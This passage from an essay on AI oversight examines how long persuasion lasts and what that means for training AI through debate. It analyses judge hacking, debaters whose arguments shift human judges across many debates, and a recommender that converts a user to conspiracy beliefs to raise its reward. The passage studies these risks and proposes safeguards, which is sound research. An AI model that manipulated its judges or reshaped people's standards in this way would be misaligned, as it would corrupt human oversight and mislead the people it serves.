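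Corrections may fade because people remember a claim without its correction. For example, a warning label gives readers a reason to distrust a believable story, but they may believe the story again if they later remember it without the label. When a rebuttal addresses a person's own reasons for a belief, that person could find it harder to recall the belief without the rebuttal, although no experiment described here has tested whether this makes the correction's effect last.

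### Differences in measurement

Some of the contrast between studies may come from how researchers measured retention.

Canvassing trials miss any fading in the first days after the conversation. The trial on attitudes to immigrants measured an effect on policy support of 0.11 standard deviations after a week and 0.08 after about four and a half months. Based on the power curve that roughly fits the British policy conversations, 46 percent of the one-week effect should remain at four and a half months. That would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is well inside the later estimate's interval of 0.02 to 0.14. So the effects of deep canvassing on immigration attitudes may have faded at least as fast as those of an AI's arguments about policy. The Miami results fit the curve less well, but they are less precise.

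The statement that conspiracy beliefs did not change over two months probably refers to average belief, while the British figures are differences between groups. Under a harsh assumption about dropouts, about two thirds of the debunking effect would remain at two months, compared with about one third on the policy curve, so the contrast would be smaller but would not disappear.

Studies that select people because they have just rated a false claim highly can underestimate how much of the attitude change lasts. This selection might explain part of the fading for psychology misconceptions, but it cannot explain why the effect on conspiracy beliefs seemed to last so well.

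Polite answers could explain a small difference in retention between studies, but probably not one as large as the difference between policy conversations and debunking dialogues. If a policy conversation moves people by 10 points and 4 remain after a month, politeness would have to account for 6 of the 10 points for the real change to have lasted completely. People in debunking dialogues had the same reasons to be polite, and their answers hardly moved back.

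Maertens and colleagues count being tested on the material as a kind of booster. Repeated surveys soon after a conversation might likewise help people remember it or their answers. A short summary of someone's own conspiracy theory may be especially easy to recognise two months later.

### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effortful thinking | Change lasts longer when people scrutinise the arguments | Writing out reactions often helped; friendly chats about a perfect day had short-lived effects | Misconceptions rebounded as much after a dialogue as after a passage; AI effects did not clearly fade faster than human ones |
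| New information | Refuting a specific claim lasts; reminders and warm feelings fade | Conspiracy beliefs stayed lower; warmth towards the other party faded within a week | Fact-checks lost much of their effect within weeks; canvassers' stories had effects for months |
| Memory | Loss is fast and then slow; reminders restore the effect | Decay often has this shape; some boosters worked | Repeating a video improved memory but barely strengthened the effect |
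| Surroundings | Change lasts longer when people hear little else about the issue | Effects faded in general elections; people rarely returned to psychology misconceptions | Canvassing effects survived an attack ad and a hostile campaign |
| Sleeper effect | Persuasion grows as people forget why they distrusted the message | Effects of distrusted messages held steady on average and sometimes grew | No average growth beyond that in the no-message group; the conditions rarely match these conversations |
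| Measurement | Differences shrink when studies use the same timing and comparison | The immigration canvass fits the same curve as AI policy conversations | Conspiracy and policy results still differ after rough adjustments |

The evidence fits a combination of forgetting, competing considerations and change in the comparison group better than any single explanation. It cannot show how much each contributes, because no study described here compares different kinds of belief while keeping the people, persuader and interval the same.

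Such an experiment would have the same participants talk with one language model about several topics, which might include a factual misconception, a conspiracy theory, a little-discussed policy and a policy that divides the parties. For each topic, researchers would randomly assign each participant to a persuasive conversation or a placebo. Participants would rate the same statements on the same scale before the conversation, straight after it, and again after a week, a month and six months. A memory test at the end would show whether people had forgotten the arguments or had changed their minds back despite remembering them.

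A moderately large experiment would be enough. If two kinds of conversation each move people by 10 points, and 80 percent of one effect and 40 percent of the other remains, the later effects differ by 4 points. If people's answers vary by about 15 points after adjustment for their baseline answers, an experiment with roughly 440 people in each persuasive and placebo group at follow-up would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 2,782 people after five to ten months.

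## What a debate verdict needs, and what lasting change in the judge would add

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. The judge may know far less than either debater. How quickly persuasion fades matters less here than in an election campaign because the judge votes straight away, but it becomes more important when the same person judges many debates.

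### How a verdict becomes a reward

In its simplest form, a debate has five steps.

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about both places, because the debaters have narrowed their disagreement to one point. The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and if that is true, honesty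 is the best way to win.

During training, both debaters can be copies of the same model. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of statements that won and less likely to produce the kinds that lost. People who use the finished model get its answer without a debate, so by then the effect of the verdicts is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

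Because judges' time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer could argue that a research assistant trained through debate is safe to use inside an AI company. Its design also uses a simulated human judge. In both designs, one human verdict can influence many debates that no person reads.

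### Why fading gives no protection

Suppose a judge rates how likely Alice's answer is to be right, from 0 to 100, and votes for her if the rating is above 50. If y is the rating straight after the debate, then

Alice's reward = +1 if y > 50, and −1 otherwise

The formula does not include the judge's rating a week later. If the judge starts at 42, reaches 55 by the end of the debate and falls back to 44 within a week, Alice still gets her reward. By then training may have adjusted the model, and the drop in the judge's rating does not undo that. Later verdicts could, but only if judges stop rewarding the same kind of argument.

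Because the verdict is a choice between two answers, a moderate shift in attitude can change it. Among people who at first opposed the policy in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across groups of human persuaders. Most of the average effect later faded, but if those people had been judges, their verdicts would already have entered the training data.

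One mistaken verdict does little harm. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by a common human bias. Temporary persuasion is therefore dangerous when some kind of argument reliably misleads judges for the few minutes a debate lasts, because training will find and reinforce such arguments.

Researchers call it judge hacking when debaters learn to exploit the judge, and it can happen even if the judge has no memory. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe an experiment by Wells and others in which a language model judged debates about mathematics. Training made the answers more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A language model normally keeps nothing from one debate to the next unless someone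 retrains it, so lasting change in the judge is unlikely to explain the exploitation.

### A second vote after a delay

If persuasion often fades, developers could catch some wrong verdicts by asking judges to vote again after a week or a month and rewarding the winner only if the verdict stands. Suppose judges vote for a claim when they rate it above 50, a false but well-presented argument raises every judge's rating by 12 points, and 40 percent of that shift remains at the second vote. Judges who started between 38 and 50 get the first vote wrong. By the second vote, those who started below 45.2 have dropped back under 50. If starting ratings are spread evenly between 38 and 50, the second vote corrects 60 percent of the wrong verdicts, the same as the share of the shift that faded. If 90 percent of the shift had remained, it would have corrected only 10 percent.

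But the same arithmetic applies when the winning argument is true. If a judge starts with a false belief, hears a good correction and then forgets it, the second vote will cancel a correct verdict. A delayed vote therefore favours whatever the judge believed before the debate. Showing the judge the transcript again would reduce forgetting, but would also expose the judge to the same persuasion again.

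The delay also creates a problem for Buhl and colleagues' plan, which relies on continuing to train the system while people use it. The harm that a misaligned system can do before training corrects it grows in proportion to the number of actions it takes between updates. They imagine a research agent that works in runs of about 12 hours. If verdicts took a week to become final, the agent could complete 14 runs before it could be trained on the verdict from the first.

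Rewarding the delayed verdict would also encourage the debaters to use arguments whose effects last until the second vote, whether or not those arguments are true. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this kind of problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical model of a person whose standards an AI can change.

In one of their examples, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. A system that maximises his total score over one step won't show him any. Over two steps the scores cancel out, and over three or more the system gains by converting him. Rewarding a system over a longer period can therefore make it worthwhile for the system to influence people.

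A longer period can also expose bad influence. Carroll and colleagues' other example is clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less. Similarly, a second vote would count against debaters whose tricks the judges see through within the week, but it would still reward tricks they never notice.

A delayed vote fails completely when the debate has changed the judge's standards, because the judge will sincerely vote the same way both times and comparing the votes won't reveal the change. Carroll and colleagues consider a related approach, scoring an AI by the person's final standards, on the theory that people judge better in hindsight. But a system can then earn a high score by changing the person first. In Bob's case, the system benefits from doing this even over a single step.

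Developers could avoid the bad incentive by holding second votes for a random sample of debates and keeping the results out of training. The rate of reversals would roughly show how many verdicts depend on temporary persuasion, and the reversed debates would be good ones to examine for tricks.

Other checks need no delay. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If it still changes with every statement at the end, the debate has not settled anything. Researchers could also keep only confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only those in which human judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 75.0 percent, but only 27.6 percent of the verdicts were left. This filter could also mislead, because judges who heard only one side became more confident without becoming more accurate.

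### Carry-over from one debate to the next

Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game. In their mathematical results, the judge is a fixed procedure that takes in the debate and returns a verdict. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was a program they trained in advance and then left unchanged. When two debaters each revealed three pixels of an image to it, its accuracy was 88.9 percent, compared with 59.4 percent when the pixels were chosen at random.

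They do consider debaters that use information from earlier debates and conclude that this wouldn't change the best strategy, because one debater's gain is always the other's loss. But that conclusion depends on the judge starting each debate in the same state. If a debate changes the judge, it changes the odds in the next one.

Carry-over is the part of a judge's shift in one debate that remains when the judge hears the next. It matters when the debates have something in common. For example, a judge who regularly decides whether research results are reliable may gradually become more willing to accept small pilot studies if the winning side usually argues that they are good enough evidence. A judge might also come to defer more to the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human bias in AI oversight, warns that inappropriate deference is more likely when people believe a system knows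 more than they do.

A simple model shows how such changes could build up. Let x be how far the judge has moved from their original attitude, in percentage points, straight after a debate. Let r be the share of that shift that survives until the next debate, and d the new shift that the next debate adds. Then

x(next) = r·x + d

If every debate pushes in the same direction, x rises until as much fades between debates as each debate adds. At that point x = r·x + d, which gives x = d ÷ (1 − r). The table shows the shift when each debate adds 3 points.

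| Debates heard | Shift if 30% survives (r = 0.3) | Shift if 90% survives (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Long run | 4.3 | 30.0 |

Raising r, the share that survives, from 0.3 to 0.9 makes the long-run shift seven times as large. In the long run, the judge begins each new debate with a carry-over of 1.3 points if r is 0.3 and 27 points if r is 0.9. A judge who originally rated a false position at 35 would then start at about 36 if r is 0.3. If r is 0.9, they would start at about 62 and so favour the false position before either side had spoken.

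These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured r or d for judges of AI debates. The model also leaves out ceilings and diminishing effects. A judge who is already at 90 cannot move up by 30 points, and repeated arguments probably have less effect each time.

The debates may also push in different directions. If each one is equally likely to move the judge up or down by 3 points, the average shift across many judges is zero, but individual judges still drift. The standard deviation of their shifts settles at

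d ÷ √(1 − r²)

or 3.1 points when r is 0.3 and 6.9 when r is 0.9, compared with 3.0 if nothing carries over. With high carry-over, judges would disagree more because of the debates they happened to hear earlier. A large panel would average out these differences, but a developer with only a few judges could not count on that.

### When verdicts are no longer independent

Several proposals for making debate more reliable use repeated verdicts. Buhl and colleagues would run n debates about a finished research paper and use it only if it passes them all. Suppose a judge wrongly approves a certain flawed paper 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the paper will pass all five of five debates about 0.03 percent of the time (0.2 to the fifth power). If one judge hears all five and an error in the first carries over to the others, the paper could pass all five close to 20 percent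 of the time.

In Buhl and colleagues' plan, the judge is a simulation, which need not change between debates. Its verdicts may still share errors, since they all come from the same model. Carry-over from one debate to the next would enter earlier, through the people whose verdicts the simulation learned to imitate. If those people's judgments had drifted in the same direction during data collection, their shared error would look like reliable human judgment. None of the plan's four main claims limits how far the human judges may drift, although one limits how far the AI's error rate may drift during use.

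Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. Carro and colleagues found some support for this when they combined individual human verdicts into group votes. The groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. In another analysis, discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. But each of these judges had heard only one debate. If a panel had listened to the same debaters for months, its members' views might all have shifted in the same direction, and a vote would then preserve the error.

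### Judges who endorse the change

A judge can still object later if the shift is temporary, but a lasting shift may remove the objection. Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem that they call lock-in. A developer might collect someone's standards, train a system on them, and later ask again to update the system. If the system has made the person prefer its own behaviour, the new answers will confirm the old training. Similarly, regularly retraining a debate system on new human verdicts might not correct it if its debates have shaped the judges.

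It can also be hard to say which version of the person should decide. Before the change, Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, and afterwards he wants to see them all the time. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by both his earlier and his later standards. Most readers will side with the earlier Bob. But the same mathematics could describe a patient who hated therapy at first and later valued it, and many readers would then side with the later self.

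Debates about facts partly avoid this problem, because a verdict can be checked against the facts whatever the judge now thinks. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety argument to technical questions in AI research and exclude value judgments. Moral questions would be riskier, since Lyu and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model can still influence people's answers to moral dilemmas two weeks later.

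Someone who spends months judging debates about medicine or immigration may also make different decisions about their own medical treatment, or vote differently. A developer that measures only the accuracy of verdicts will not notice these effects, which could be harmful even if every verdict was right. For example, a judge might correctly learn that experts often make a certain kind of mistake, and then begin to distrust their own doctor.

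### What an opponent changes

The persuasion experiments described so far exaggerate the danger in one respect, because in nearly all of them a person hears only one persuader, while a debate judge hears two. If Alice misleads the judge, Bob can win by pointing it out.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time than with two debaters. In the experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

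In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a story, but a 2023 study using the same collection of questions found that debate did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 team attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could not read the story at all, and the chance for judges to ask questions.

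Carro and colleagues ran the most recent test with human judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

| What the judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
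|---|---|---|
| Debate about the claim they were judging | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvement in the top row is statistically significant, and the change with a consultant is not. But the debate judges started below 50 percent, so guessing alone would have raised their score, while the consultancy judges started at chance. Accuracy was about 9 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy. Judging from the percentages, each group had about 80 to 90 people, which gives an interval from roughly −6 to 24 points for that difference. The result favours debate, but it is not strong evidence that an opponent protects judges.

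The judges in the last row read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic, so their results bear on carry-over. Their final accuracy was not clearly better than chance (interval 49 to 67 percent). Carro and colleagues think the benefit of debate transferred. If it did, the effect of misleading arguments might transfer too, but the evidence for either is weak.

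Debate also removes one incentive for lasting influence. Carroll and colleagues worry that a single system will make people easier to satisfy because this increases its reward. In debate, the two sides' rewards add up to zero, so neither gains if the judge becomes easier to please in general. If training also rewards each debate separately, a debater gains nothing from preparing the judge for the next one. Arguments that win the current debate could still influence the judge in later ones as a side effect.

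Two equally skilled debaters could cancel each other's influence and leave d close to zero, but not if one side is easier to argue, for instance because it fits what the judge already believes. A debater also might not object to a tactic that it uses itself. If both debaters win by making more claims than anyone can check, the judge may gradually come to see a long list of claims as a good argument.

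*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, raised the question of whether people could judge debates accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. AI systems have since been more persuasive than elite human debaters in one-sided text chats, which makes the question more pressing but doesn't answer it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four games as the system being overseen became stronger.

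No study appears to have followed human judges of AI debates over weeks or months to see whether their standards changed. Carro and colleagues gave each judge only one debate, in a single session, so that earlier debates could not influence later verdicts. That is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it cannot show whether judging one debate changes how a person judges the next. The concern about lasting change in judges is therefore an inference from other kinds of persuasion.

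### Lasting change can be learning

If a debate convinces someone that supersonic airliners once carried passengers, they should still believe it a month later. Irving and colleagues hope that people can learn to judge better or will improve with practice, and either would require something to carry over from one debate to the next. In the model, x can equally be movement towards the truth. If debates usually favour the correct side, judges become experienced when r is high and have to relearn the same lessons when it is low.

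A lasting change in a judge can make later verdicts better or worse. The debunking dialogues seem to have corrected false beliefs for two months, while the medical students who had learned an error from an AI kept making it after the advice stopped. A developer who found that 90 percent of a shift survived between debates would still have to test the judges on questions with known answers to find out whether their verdicts had become better or worse.

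### Protecting the judges

Rotating judges limits how long a shift can build up. With 3 points per debate and r at 0.9, a judge who stops after five debates has moved by about 12 points, instead of the 30 they would eventually reach by continuing. If r is 0.3, stopping after five makes no difference, because the shift has already levelled off. Rotation requires recruiting and training more people, and it discards experience that may have been useful. It also doesn't protect against an argument that misleads every new judge for ten minutes.

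Longer gaps between sessions give shifts more time to fade, though lengthening the gap further may help less and less. If each debate adds 3 points and r comes from the power curve that roughly fits the British policy conversations, the long-run shift is about 17 points for daily debates, 7 for weekly ones and 5 for monthly ones.

Even those figures may be too optimistic. The model assumes that each shift fades at a constant rate, but on the power curve older shifts fade more slowly, so they accumulate. If the shifts from 30 weekly debates each followed that curve and all pushed in the same direction, they would add up to about 30 points, not 7. The curve is based on one-sided conversations and only two measurements, so developers can't use it to decide how long a gap to leave between debates, but it does suggest that a week off would not return a judge to their starting point.

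The most informative safeguard is to assess judges before they start and again at regular intervals. They could grade a fixed set of practice debates with known answers and rate general statements, such as claims about how much a pilot study can prove. Buhl and colleagues propose a related test that compares human verdicts with the truth in fields where people can check the answer, such as mathematics. They warn that the results might not carry over to other fields.

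The tests need a comparison group, as in a persuasion experiment. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person changes with the AI and how they would have changed without it. To estimate that difference, a developer could randomly assign some recruits to unrelated work for the same period and give them the same tests.

Such a programme would detect large shifts much more easily than small ones. If answers have a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjustment for the baseline, a developer would need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 3 points. Detecting a shift of 30 points would take only a handful in each group. The test questions would have to vary, or judges might remember their earlier answers.

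If the tests showed that judges had become less accurate, replacing them would protect only future verdicts. The developer would also need a record of who judged each debate and when, to discard the verdicts those judges had given since their last good test. It would then have to restore a version of the model saved before it was trained on those verdicts.
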